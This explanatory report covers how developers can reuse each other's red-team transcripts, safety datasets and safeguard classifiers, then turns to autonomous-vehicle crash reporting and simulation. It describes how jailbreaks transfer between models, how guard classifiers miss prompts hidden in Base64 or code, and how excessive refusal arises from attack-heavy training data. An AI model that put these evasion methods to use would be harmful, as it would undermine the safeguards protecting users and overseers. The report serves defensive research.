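Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 10,329 prompts (33 jailbreak strategies applied to 313 requests) ten times. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. The paper measured a prompt's strength on one model by its average score there, and counted the prompt as succeeding on another model if the best of that model's ten replies scored at least 0.5.

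Angell and colleagues also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. A model turns each prompt into a long list of internal numbers, called its representation. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations in each model, then calculated how much the two sets overlapped.

The more similar two models were on this measure, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. This relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Prediction was never weak between highly similar models, and it was strong between some dissimilar ones. High similarity is therefore a good reason to use another lab's transcripts, but low similarity is little reason to reject them.

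To check that similarity was a cause of jailbreak transfer, the researchers took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair on the other's answers to harmless requests. In one pair the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that worked on the trained model became more effective against the model it had learned from. If a company trains partly on a competitor's outputs, the two companies can probably learn more from each other's transcripts than you would expect of separate developers.

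Two labs could calculate this overlap without exchanging their models. Each would run the same public prompts through its own model and share only the lists of neighbours. These lists still reveal something about the model, so a lab might want an agreement before sharing them.

Chang and colleagues traced part of the mismatch to how far a prompt's representation lay along a direction associated with refusing, measured at one layer of each network. Changing this value, prompt by prompt, to match a model from another pretraining run closed about 49% of the gap between a different-run correlation and a same-run one. They tried this on only one data recipe.

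### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Some red-teamers attack a model by altering its internal representations instead of writing a prompt. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on inputs can also work on another model, while attacks on representations generally do not unless the two models' representations line up.

Suppose one network turns an input x into H internal numbers, φ(x), and combines them using weights w, so its output is w · φ(x). A second network stores the same numbers in rotated form and rotates its weights to match, so the two give the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore affects both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds the same δ to each network's internal numbers, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation that separates them.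 If Q is random, the second change is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one. When δ is the most efficient attack of its size on the first network, the second change is typically 1/√H as large as the first. With 4,096 internal numbers, that is 1/64, or less than 2%.

Real models don't compute identical functions, so even text prompts transfer imperfectly, but the experiments followed the same pattern. Attacks on one language model's representations mostly failed on independently developed models. They worked consistently across 13 versions of one Llama model, which were fine-tuned on three different datasets and had almost identical representations.

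Gupta and colleagues also tuned a text attack on two models that accept both images and text, then tried it on 14 others, where its success rate ranged from 0% to 100%. It seemed to work better on models built around the same language model. Two earlier studies had found that images tuned to break one such model did not break others. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to each model using its own adapter to convert images into internal numbers, which makes a tuned image behave like an attack on representations. They tested only designs with such an adapter, and their attacks on language-model representations varied a lot from one attempt to the next.

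The text in a red-team transcript is worth trying on almost any language model. A contributor's tuned images and its records of tampering with internal numbers are probably useful only to developers that build on the same base model.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. Both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models.

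One of these tests was very close to borrowing transcripts. It used conversations in which a user tries to talk a model out of following its developer's instructions. Human red-teamers had found the user's messages while working with particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them word for word on the other models. Both Claude models did slightly better than o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI notes that this was to be expected, because the conversations targeted its own models, and that other models may have weaknesses the test does not cover. A replayed script also can't adapt to the new model's replies, as a human attacker would.

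A second test applied about 20 jailbreak variations to each of 60 forbidden questions. The automated grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the difference came from grading errors. The grader tended to mark a polite redirection as a failure and a blunt refusal as a success, and it made more of these mistakes on Claude's replies. A recipient that uses a contributor's grader along with its prompts could get similarly misleading scores.

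The larger differences remained after this check. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models, were clearly easier to break. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found this, each using its own tests. It also quotes OpenAI's explanation that the exercise makes evaluation more transparent and keeps testing each lab's models in new and difficult ways.

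The weaknesses that Anthropic found in OpenAI's models, such as cooperating with misuse, mostly matched problems OpenAI was already working on, so by OpenAI's account the exercise seems to have mainly confirmed known problems. OpenAI also saw value in Anthropic's tests of less conventional situations, such as whistleblowing, which OpenAI had not prioritised. New kinds of test may therefore have been more useful to OpenAI than more prompts of a familiar kind.

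### How many borrowed prompts to run, and what a pass means

A recipient should ask for prompts that worked only occasionally as well as reliable ones. In Chang and colleagues' study, about 41% of the prompts that reliably broke one model did not reliably break a model with a different recipe, averaged over both directions. A recipient given only the contributor's reliable jailbreaks would therefore miss about the same share of the study's prompts that reliably break its own model. Nearly all of the missed prompts would have worked on the contributor's model some of the time. A prompt worked at least nine times in ten on one model and at most one time in ten on the other in only 0.4% of comparisons.

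A reasonable first test uses about 300 prompts drawn at random from the contributor's collection. If 1% of the collection worked on the recipient's model, the sample would include at least one working prompt 95% of the time. So if none of the 300 works, the true share is probably below 1%. Ruling out a share of 5% with the same confidence takes 59 prompts. These figures treat every prompt as a separate trial. If the 300 prompts all use the same ten templates, the recipient has tested closer to ten distinct attacks.

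Each prompt also needs several attempts, because a model's replies vary. If a prompt works one time in ten, the chance of missing it is 90% with one attempt, 35% with ten, and 12% with 20. Repeated attempts need not take much computing for a small model. Chang and colleagues generated and judged about 125,000 replies per model, including replies to other kinds of prompt, in under two hours on one graphics processor.

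An automated judge can do the first sorting, but people should read the replies it flags. In a hand-labeled sample from the 150 models, only about half of the replies the judge flagged were real failures, though it missed only about 2% of the real failures. The people reading the flagged replies need to apply the recipient's own rules. In one of OpenAI's tests, the developer told the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described what looked like a life-threatening allergic reaction. All the models dropped the poetry and gave plain advice. The test scored this as a failure, although OpenAI considers it the right response.

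A confirmed failure is useful however different the two models are. A pass can have several explanations besides a robust model:

- The model may have seen the prompt, or one very like it, in training. Chang and colleagues removed 240 of their original 6,532 prompts to avoid this. A lab that decides to train on borrowed transcripts likewise needs to hold some back for testing.
- The model may not have understood the request. OpenAI thought this was why the Claude models resisted some disguised requests, and a more capable successor might understand them and comply.
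- The test may be too easy. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100% on one of OpenAI's tests of keeping a password secret, so it could not tell them apart.
- The attack may need small changes to suit the new model, which a replayed prompt cannot make.

Even a perfect score on borrowed prompts is a poor reason for the recipient to cut its own red-teaming. The contributor's red-teamers stopped once they had broken the contributor's model, and they weren't looking for the recipient's particular weaknesses. Borrowed prompts that work once or twice in 20 attempts are a good starting point for the recipient's red-teamers, because a small change in wording may turn an occasional failure into a reliable one.

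## Training models and safeguard classifiers on another lab's transcripts

A lab that receives another lab's transcripts can also fine-tune its own model on them to answer similar requests better, or train a safeguard classifier on them to catch such requests.

Fine-tuning a model on another lab's refusals makes each word of them more likely as output, so the model picks up that lab's phrasing, length and readiness to refuse along with the refusals themselves. A classifier instead takes a reply as input and outputs a label, and instructions for making a poison are harmful whichever model wrote them. Training a classifier should therefore depend less on whose model produced the text, though it still depends on whose rules produced the labels. Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023), a typical classifier, is a language model that sorts prompts and replies by a list of risk categories, which another developer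 can change.

### Public sets that developers already train on

BeaverTails and Anthropic's HH-RLHF are older collections of rated replies. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) gives their sizes, and *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the models that wrote the replies. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak for training models directly. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced WildGuardMix, which was built to train a classifier also called WildGuard. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) built a dataset that companies could use commercially.

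| Set | Contents | Models that wrote the replies | Examples of reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | About 86,000 training examples, half on harmlessness and half on helpfulness | Mainly one 52-billion-parameter model | WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 took prompts from it |
| BeaverTails | About 300,000 question-and-answer pairs, rated separately for helpfulness and harm | Alpaca 7B | Chang and colleagues' second safety mix |
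| WildJailbreak | 262,000 pairs: harmful and harmless requests, plain or in the form of a jailbreak | GPT-3.5 | Safety training of Ai2's OLMo 2 1B |
| WildGuardMix | 92,000 labeled items in 13 risk categories | Eight smaller models and GPT-4 | Safety training of OLMo 2 1B |
| Aegis 2.0 | 34,248 labeled prompts and exchanges | Mistral 7B, with refusals from Gemma 2 27B | Nvidia's own classifiers |

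Anthropic's prompts appear in four of these five sets, including BeaverTails, which drew many of its questions from the company's separate red-team set. A recipient that trains on WildGuardMix and tests on Aegis 2.0 should therefore remove duplicates first. The labels in those two sets could also share GPT-4's mistakes, because GPT-4 labeled much of WildGuardMix, and Ghosh and colleagues chose the panel of models that labeled the replies in Aegis 2.0 partly for its agreement with WildGuard.

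Licences can also block reuse. According to Ghosh and colleagues, commercial use of WildGuardMix is restricted because GPT-4 generated 85% of its training data, and BeaverTails has a similar problem because its responses came from Alpaca, which was trained on the outputs of OpenAI models. A company should check the terms of the model that generated the transcripts as well as the dataset's licence.

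### Own replies against borrowed ones

A recipient can use only the prompts and have its own model write new replies. To test whether this is safer, Wang and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation. This method makes a model more likely to produce a chosen reply to each prompt relative to a rejected one. They used the same 10,000 prompts for every model and changed only the source of the replies, then tested each model on 100 harmful requests.

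When both replies came from the model itself, with a separate scoring model picking the better one, attacks succeeded 14% of the time on average. When both came from a pool of models or from the original dataset, the rate was 22% to 28%. It was highest, at 54% to 57%, when another model's good reply was paired with the model's own bad one. A recipient could easily make that mistake, since a contributor's refusal paired with a failure from the recipient's own model looks like ideal training data.

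Wang and colleagues think these mixed pairs let the model meet the training objective by imitating GPT-4o's style, without learning what made a reply safe. A simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's replies from the model's own almost perfectly, and the training error fell to nearly zero within a few steps. Matching the replies for length, formatting or relevance barely helped or made things worse, so the researchers didn't find the exact cue. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly differed between the sources, so an ordinary capability test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

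In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on their own replies to harmful and harmless prompts. For each harmful prompt, they told the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, then kept the reasoning and refusal if Llama Guard 3 judged the reply safe. They removed the added instruction before training. For comparison, they used two existing sets of replies from other models: SafeChain, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the same prompts, and STAR-1, which contains 1,000 selected examples from a larger model.

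| Model and training data | Harmful replies | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 26% | 0.4% | 76.1 |
| Own replies | 6% | 1.2% | 78.4 |
| SafeChain | 39% | 1.2% | 78.7 |
| STAR-1 | 18% | 6.8% | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, before training | 52% | 0.4% | 67.7 |
| Own replies | 25% | 1.6% | 67.6 |
| SafeChain | 44% | 1.6% | 64.1 |
| STAR-1 | 14% | 12.0% | 64.5 |

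*Harmful replies are averages over three tests, and reasoning scores over four.*

Training on SafeChain made Qwen3 8B considerably less safe, an example of negative transfer. Of the seven models in the study, it helped the four that started with the highest rates of harmful replies (between 52% and 67%) and hurt the three that started with the lowest (between 26% and 47%). One possible explanation is that training on another developer's replies moves a model towards that developer's level of caution, which makes a model that was already more cautious less safe.

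Training a model on its own replies did not always produce the safest result. Training on STAR-1 made the DeepSeek model safer than training on its own replies did, but the model then refused 12% of harmless requests and reasoned less well. These comparisons also involve several differences in method at once. In a cleaner test, Lee and colleagues had a small Qwen model and a small DeepSeek model write refusals in the same way, then trained each on the other's. The DeepSeek model's combined safety score improved by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 when it was trained on its own refusals. But both models reasoned less well after training on the other's refusals, and the Qwen model's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points.

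Lee and colleagues also prove that a model's own replies require the smallest change to the model. Suppose a share α of a model's replies to some prompt would pass the safety filter. For any source of training replies that all pass,

distance from the model = −log α + distance from the model's own passing replies

where distance means KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first term is the same for every source. The second is zero only if the training replies match the model's own passing replies in their natural proportions. A small distance doesn't make a model safe, but it leaves less room for damage to its other abilities.

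As a related check before training, a recipient can measure the perplexity of the borrowed replies, which is how poorly its model predicts them. On a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, STAR-1 had a perplexity of 7.35, roughly equivalent to guessing among seven equally likely words at each step. The model's own replies had a perplexity of 1.55.

### When borrowed replies are worth having

Lee and colleagues' method only works if the model can already recognise harm and refuse when told to, so it may not help a model without safety training. *WildTeaming at Scale* tested such a model, Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on general examples with the refusals removed. Plain harmful requests succeeded 59% of the time. Adding 200,000 WildJailbreak examples, with replies by GPT-3.5, to the training data cut this to 3%, while refusals of ordinary harmless questions rose only from 8.4% to 8.8%.

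In that study, the purpose of the replies mattered more than their source. When the researchers instead added a mix of older public sets, including HH-RLHF, the success rate rose to 66%. They attribute this to the fact that those sets record which of two replies people preferred, and the better of two bad replies is a poor example to copy. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* similarly used only the questions from BeaverTails, because training on the set produced an unsafe model.

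Training a model to reason can weaken its refusals, but very little borrowed data is sometimes enough to restore them. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) did this in a 7-billion-parameter model by adding as few as 50 STAR-1 examples to its training, without lowering its reasoning scores. However, in about 37% of its safe replies, the model still reasoned its way towards complying, so the refusals may be less secure than they appear from the test scores.

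A third option is for the model being trained to write its own replies and a teacher model to correct them, so that the model learns from the teacher's judgement without copying its replies. In *SafeSteer* (2026), which used this method, the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the trained model did not learn to do the same.

### Classifiers on unfamiliar models and attacks

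Comparing Nvidia's classifier with Ai2's, WildGuard, directly tests whether it matters which model wrote a reply. Nvidia's classifier was trained on replies from only two models, and most of the test replies in WildGuardMix came from other models. WildGuard was trained on replies from the same group of models as the test. Nvidia's classifier still scored an F1 of 0.757 on those replies, compared with WildGuard's 0.754. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed harm and false alarms.) The classifiers did less well on each other's prompts. Nvidia's scored 0.821 on WildGuardMix's prompts, compared with WildGuard's 0.889, and WildGuard scored 0.819 on Nvidia's prompts, compared with 0.868 for Nvidia's classifier.

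WildGuard scored 0.928 at recognising refusals on its developers' own test, but it did much worse when Chang and colleagues used it as an automated judge of 150 small models. They found that it had often mistaken refusals for compliance. A lab that borrows a classifier should therefore have people check the classifier's labels on a few hundred replies from the lab's own model.

A classifier's performance drops more on unfamiliar attacks than on unfamiliar models. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, which blocked 72% of 100 plain harmful prompts but only 20% of prompts hidden in computer code and 12% of those in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. Some of these gaps are easy to close. The small classifier in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) caught 7 of 100 Base64 prompts without decoding and all 100 when the system decoded them first.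 It caught none of 60 prompts from another attack family at its normal threshold and all 60 at a much lower one. But lowering a threshold usually blocks more harmless prompts, so a recipient has to measure the effect on both harmful and harmless prompts.

Public benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well safeguard classifiers detect new attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 new prompts its researchers wrote. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored highest on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian fell by only 6.5 points. The researchers suspect that some classifiers were trained on the public prompts. The exact figures are uncertain because one team wrote all 145 new prompts, but a 57-point drop is too large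 to be due to chance.

### Small models as tripwires

Some jailbreaks look harmless until a model answers them. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) presents a safeguard that relies on attacks against one model often working on another. Before a prompt reaches the main model, a tiny model with about 130 million parameters writes 20 draft replies. Llama Guard 2 then checks the prompt with each draft, and the system blocks the prompt if Llama Guard 2 flags at least four drafts (more than 15%).

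The system can catch an attack that only sometimes works on the small model, because harmless prompts almost never produce a harmful draft. If each draft independently had a 30% chance of being flagged, the system would block the prompt 89% of the time. At 10%, it would block the prompt only 13% of the time, so attacks that rarely transfer to the small model would usually get through.

The drafts reduced missed attacks by an average of 32% compared with running Llama Guard 2 on the prompt alone. The reduction was 57% for one automated attack method and 8% for another. Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%. Blocking an attack took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the full reply from one of the large models and then checking it took over five minutes. Compared with that slower method, the drafts reduced misses by 17% on average, but the results varied so much that the drafts must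 have missed more attacks in some set-ups.

Cai and colleagues' design doesn't require developers to exchange transcripts. A developer can use another company's public model as the tripwire, even one with a quite different architecture, and can test the idea in an afternoon on past attacks against its own systems.

### Images and speech

A vision-language model usually consists of a language model with an image encoder attached, so its refusals depend heavily on the language part. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) measured this on Qwen2-VL 7B. The original model answered 0.38% of harmful queries, but after general-purpose fine-tuning of the language part alone, it answered 45%. Safety training on sets of several images, when it changed only the language part, reduced the attack success rate to 7.88%, although the study's own attack could still succeed against models after extensive safety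 training.

Text safety data can therefore probably help a vision-language model, since it trains the part that controls refusals. It won't cover every case, because an image can contain the harmful part of a request while the text looks harmless, and an attacker can tune an image to act on the encoder, which text training doesn't change. In the same study, conventional tuned images stopped working entirely once safety training had also changed the encoder. Nvidia trained *Nemotron 3 Content Safety*, one of its newer classifiers, on safety data that includes images.

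For speech, a simpler partial solution is to transcribe what the user says and pass the transcript to a text classifier. The transcript leaves out tone of voice and anything hidden in the sound itself, and a transcription error may remove the word that made the request harmful. Before relying on text data, a recipient should read a sample of the borrowed prompts aloud to its speech model and compare the refusal rate with the rate for the same prompts typed.

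### Rules, labels and excessive refusal

Differences in content policy are a form of concept shift, so more data from the same contributor won't fix them. They can also arise within one company as its policy changes. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a move from refusing outright to giving a safe answer where possible. A developer with the newer policy would teach its model the wrong behaviour by training on transcripts in which a flat refusal is marked as correct. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B (Experimental)*, a classifier, avoids part of this problem by letting users supply their own policy.

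Even under one policy, Ghosh and colleagues' annotators agreed only about 74% of the time, and their dataset includes a "Needs Caution" label that a recipient can treat as safe or unsafe. The annotators also labeled whole conversations rather than individual replies, so a harmful request followed by a refusal counted as unsafe. A classifier trained with those labels applied to the replies scored 0.511 on WildGuardMix's replies, compared with 0.753 when a panel of models labeled each reply separately. A recipient that missed in the documentation that the labels cover whole conversations would train its classifier to block refusals.

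Red-team transcripts also contain mostly attacks, which can teach a model to refuse too much. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this to harmless cues that appear alongside harmful requests in training, so that the model learns to refuse when it sees the cue alone. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process because of the word "kill." *WildTeaming at Scale* measured the effect with harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. A model trained on only the harmful half of WildJailbreak refused 54% of them, compared with 1.6% for a model trained on both halves. The model trained only on harmful data also let through fewer real jailbreaks (0.2%, compared with 1.7%). A standard test of plain harmless questions barely detected the over-refusal (10.0% refused, compared with 8.8%).

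Excessive refusal can also affect some users more than others. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH-RLHF, found that training on the dataset can produce exaggerated refusals that vary with the demographic group mentioned. An average refusal rate would not show this variation.

### What to borrow, and signs of trouble

For a developer whose model already refuses most harmful requests, the prompts and labels are usually worth more than the replies.

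| Decision | Sensible starting point | Sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier or the model? | A classifier first, since it is easier to remove or replace | It blocks the contributor's attacks but misses ones that the recipient's own red-teamers have just written |
| Use the contributor's replies? | Only if the recipient's model can't write good refusals when told to | Training error drops to almost nothing within a few steps, or reasoning scores fall |
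| How many harmless examples? | As many as harmful ones, including harmless prompts that look like attacks | Refusals of those lookalikes rise while the score on plain questions stays flat |
| Whose labels? | The recipient's, after its staff relabel a sample | Reviewers keep overturning the classifier's decisions on one topic |
| When to replace the data? | When red-teamers find a new kind of attack | Public benchmark scores hold steady while misses on recent attacks increase |

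## Reusing driving disengagements and crash reports on a different vehicle

A developer can replay a red-team transcript on another model with little or no change. To replay a driving failure on a different vehicle, the developer must first reconstruct the road and the traffic, and the records that companies must file with regulators contain little of the information needed to do so.

### What companies must report in late 2026

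California approved new rules for self-driving vehicles on April 28, 2026. They replace disengagement reports with four monthly reports, which the DMV's *Order to Adopt* specifies. Reporting starts 120 days after the rules take effect, or late August 2026 if they took effect on approval.

| Report | What triggers it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Date, time, coordinates, and a plain-language cause under a heading such as software, weather or construction |
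| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a live traffic lane, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away | Place, speed limit, length of the stop, how it ended, and whether the car blocked emergency crews or rail tracks |
| Hard braking | The system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Place, the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and closing speed, and how hard the car braked |
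| Mileage | Any testing on public roads | Miles that each car drove itself |

The old disengagement reports covered only testing, not commercial service. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), all the new reports except the one on hard braking also apply to companies with a deployment permit, which allows commercial service.

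The main rule for crash reports is a federal one, NHTSA's Standing General Order, last amended in June 2025. It requires a report if automation was engaged in the 30 seconds before a crash that was serious enough. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* lists a death, a trip to hospital and an air bag deployment among the triggers. In May 2026, NHTSA sought approval in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* to continue this reporting for three more years, with modifications. California now requires the same report in full for crashes in the state, and its rule would remain in force if the federal government rescinded the order. The Assembly's overview counts 927 reported crashes in the 12 months before June 2026.

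California's DMV can also demand much more detailed records after a crash or system failure, including sensor data from the last 30 seconds, the braking and steering commands, and camera footage that marks the objects the car was tracking. Test cars must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the company must keep it for three years. These records contain most of what another developer would need, but only the regulator receives them in full. The public may request a version in which companies can black out trade secrets.

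Waymo's freeway failures of 2026 could have been missing from all the routine reports. Its cars hit nothing, so no crash report was due. A driverless car has no test driver to take over, so there is no disengagement to report, and a car that keeps driving through a closed lane may not brake hard or get stuck, which would otherwise be reported. Since July, police officers who see a self-driving car break a traffic rule have been able to issue a notice, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, but an officer has to be there. Another operator would have learned most about the failures from the recall.

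### What an entry looks like

Sandhaus and colleagues reproduce part of a real California crash form, which Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, filed in 2021:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Cruise LLC |
| Date | August 30, 2021 |
| Time | 8:40 p.m. |
| Vehicle | Chevrolet Bolt |
| State of registration | California |

The form is for settling liability, and its instructions also ask for the insurer's identification number and any property damage, including to dogs and parked vehicles. Sandhaus and colleagues also list the car's speed at the moment of the crash and information about the safety driver among the details missing from public crash datasets. The event recorders that Europe requires in highly automated vehicles don't capture the car's location or path either.

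California's braking report comes closer to a usable test. Suppose an entry gives a distance of 20 metres to another vehicle and a closing speed of 10 metres per second. If the other vehicle held its speed, the car needed to brake at 10² / (2 × 20) = 2.5 metres per second squared or more to avoid a collision. A car that braked at 6 braked much harder than it had to, and another developer could check whether its own car would do the same. The form also allows the entry "no recognized object", which would flag a car that braked for nothing.

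But the entry doesn't record what was behind the car or in the next lane. It also omits the car's own lane, which matters most when the failure is being in the wrong lane. The coordinates are too coarse to identify it, because four decimal places locate a car to within about 11 metres from north to south, and a US freeway lane is about 3.7 metres wide.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

For years, journalists and investors ranked companies by dividing their California test miles by their disengagements. This ranking depends heavily on where each company drives. Suppose two companies have identical cars that need a takeover once every 10,000 miles on freeways and once every 1,000 miles in cities. Each drives 100,000 miles. The company that drives 90% of its miles on freeways reports 19 disengagements, and the one that drives 90% in cities reports 91. The new mileage reports won't fix this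 problem, because they don't separate miles by type of road.

The number of disengagements also depends on what the company tells its test drivers. If one company tells them to take over at the first doubt and another tells them to wait until the car is clearly wrong, the more careful company will look worse. The old reports also mixed real failures with routine interventions, and two companies could have classified the same event differently.

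The new system-failure report closes one gap by requiring a company to include every such failure, even if its own simulations predict that nothing bad would have happened. The company still decides what counts as a malfunction, though, so a low count may only mean that it rarely classifies problems as malfunctions.

These reports are close to worthless as training data. A driving model learns from sensor readings or from the positions of surrounding objects over time, and an entry like "construction, driver took over" contains neither. Even a full log can't show whether the software would have recovered, because the human controls the car after the takeover. The log does show what the human chose to do, but that is only sometimes a good example to learn from, since some drivers take over because they are nervous.

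### Turning one failure into a test for another car

Suppose Waymo gave the second company its complete logs from May 18, when Waymo's cars drove between the cones of a closed lane. The second company wants to know whether its own car would do the same.

The second company first needs to know where the lanes, the signs and every cone were. A good map supplies the permanent features but not the cones. The company should work from the raw camera and lidar recordings and have people check the result. Waymo's list of the objects its software detected would be easiest to import, but one of Waymo's two explanations is that the software failed to recognise the construction zone. In that case, the list may omit important cones or label them as something harmless.

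The engineer next reconstructs the movements of other road users. They can track other vehicles more accurately after the event than the car could at the time, because the later part of the recording helps to establish where those vehicles were earlier. But the recording doesn't show anything a truck hid from Waymo's sensors. A car with sensors in other places might have seen it, so the engineer has to guess what was there.

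The company then replaces Waymo's car with its own in the same place. The result depends heavily on when the simulation hands over control. The car in the earlier braking example needs 75 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If the handover happens two seconds before the cones, only 60 metres remain, and no planner could stop in time. Handing over ten seconds earlier makes the test fair, but by the time the company's car reaches the cones, it may be in another lane or 20 metres behind where Waymo's car was, so the recorded traffic no longer matches its position.

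Recorded traffic can't react to what the second planner does. Suppose a car was following 20 metres behind Waymo's, with both travelling at 30 metres per second. If the second planner sensibly slows to 25, the recorded follower will run into it about four seconds later, and the simulation will report a crash that a real driver would almost certainly have avoided. The usual remedy is to replace the recorded follower with a simulated driver that brakes when the gap shrinks, but a simulated driver that is never distracted makes every planner look safer than it is. It makes sense to run the test with both alert and slow-reacting followers and to distrust any result that depends on which one is behind.

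The Assembly's overview cites a finding that 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. In 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into inappropriate hard braking by Cruise's cars after several such crashes, and closed it in 2024 after a software recall. A test that replays the following car's path but leaves out the braking that caused it no longer reproduces the failure.

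The company can then run the simulation, but it has to decide how much of its system to include. A simpler version gives the planner a perfect list of objects and tests only its decisions. That would catch a planner that ranks another hazard above the closed lane, which is Waymo's other explanation. It can't catch a failure to recognise the closure, because the list already identifies it. To test for that, the company must simulate what its own cameras and lidar would have picked up from their positions on its vehicle, or put out real cones on a test track.

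Counting collisions isn't enough to judge the result, since Waymo's cars didn't collide with anything. The test might instead require the car to stay out of the closed lane, or to leave it at low speed if it has already entered. The company should also run the same scene with the cones removed, because a planner that stops on every freeway would pass the first test but be dangerous when the lane is open.

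It is also worth asking Waymo to run its old software in the reconstructed scene. If the software drives through without entering the closed lane, the reconstruction is missing whatever caused the failure. Only Waymo can run this test, and it can do so without sharing any software.

### When the cause was inside the first car

Sometimes the cause of a failure is useful to other developers even though the scenario isn't. In October 2021 a test car from Pony.ai, another self-driving company, hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. NHTSA found that the automated driving system had shut down less than 2.5 seconds earlier. According to the Assembly's overview, small rounding errors had caused a diagnostic check to register the car as being in the wrong place. A different car in the same scene would simply drive down the road. But engineers at another company could find out whether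 their own software has a check that shuts the system down over a harmless rounding difference, and what happens to the steering when it does.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which struck them, stopped, and then dragged them 20 feet. Another company can reconstruct the first collision, but its own car might brake sooner or be a metre further left, and then the dragging would never happen. To test whether its car would drag the pedestrian, the company has to start the test with a person already under the car, whether or not its car would have reached that point.

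Reconstructing crashes in simulation works well for failures that began with someone else's mistake. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021) reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted Waymo's software for one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made a further 10% less severe. In the rest, another vehicle struck the simulated car from behind. Waymo was evaluating its own software, but the study shows that a company can learn something from crashes that involved only human drivers.

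### How much carries over between sensors and cities

A company that wants to train on another's recordings faces a harder problem, because its sensors record the same scene differently. Some of the difference is geometric. On a flat road, a model can estimate an object's distance from how far below the horizon it appears in the camera image. If the model was trained with a camera 2 metres above the road and then runs on one at 1.5 metres, it will estimate that a cone 45 metres away is 60 metres away. Lidar recordings also differ with the spacing of the beams. At 50 metres, beams that are 0.4 degrees apart vertically are about 35 centimetres apart, so roughly two of them hit a 70-centimetre cone. If the beams were 1.2 degrees apart, they would miss about a third of such cones.

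*ST3D* (2021) measured the loss for lidar by training a model to find cars in one public dataset and testing it on another. Waymo's dataset comes from US cities, KITTI from Karlsruhe in Germany, and nuScenes from Boston and Singapore. The nuScenes lidar has half as many beams as KITTI's. The score runs from 0 to 100, and a detection counts only if the model's box overlaps the true one by at least 70%.

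| Trained on → tested on | No adaptation | Car sizes corrected | Self-training | Both | Trained on the recipient's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo → KITTI | 27.5 | 59.2 | 61.8 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
| nuScenes → KITTI | 17.9 | 21.2 | 54.1 | 62.6 | 73.5 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 34.9 |

In self-training, the model labels the recipient's unlabeled recordings, keeps the labels it is most confident about, and trains on those.

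The very poor result in the first row comes from an almost trivial problem. American cars are bigger than German ones, so the model drew its boxes too large. *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (2020) had already identified car size as the main obstacle to transferring models between such datasets. Strict scoring exaggerates the effect, because a box with the right centre that is 12% too small in every dimension overlaps the true one by only 68% and counts as a miss. A recipient that knows the average size of local cars can fix most of this without labeling any data.

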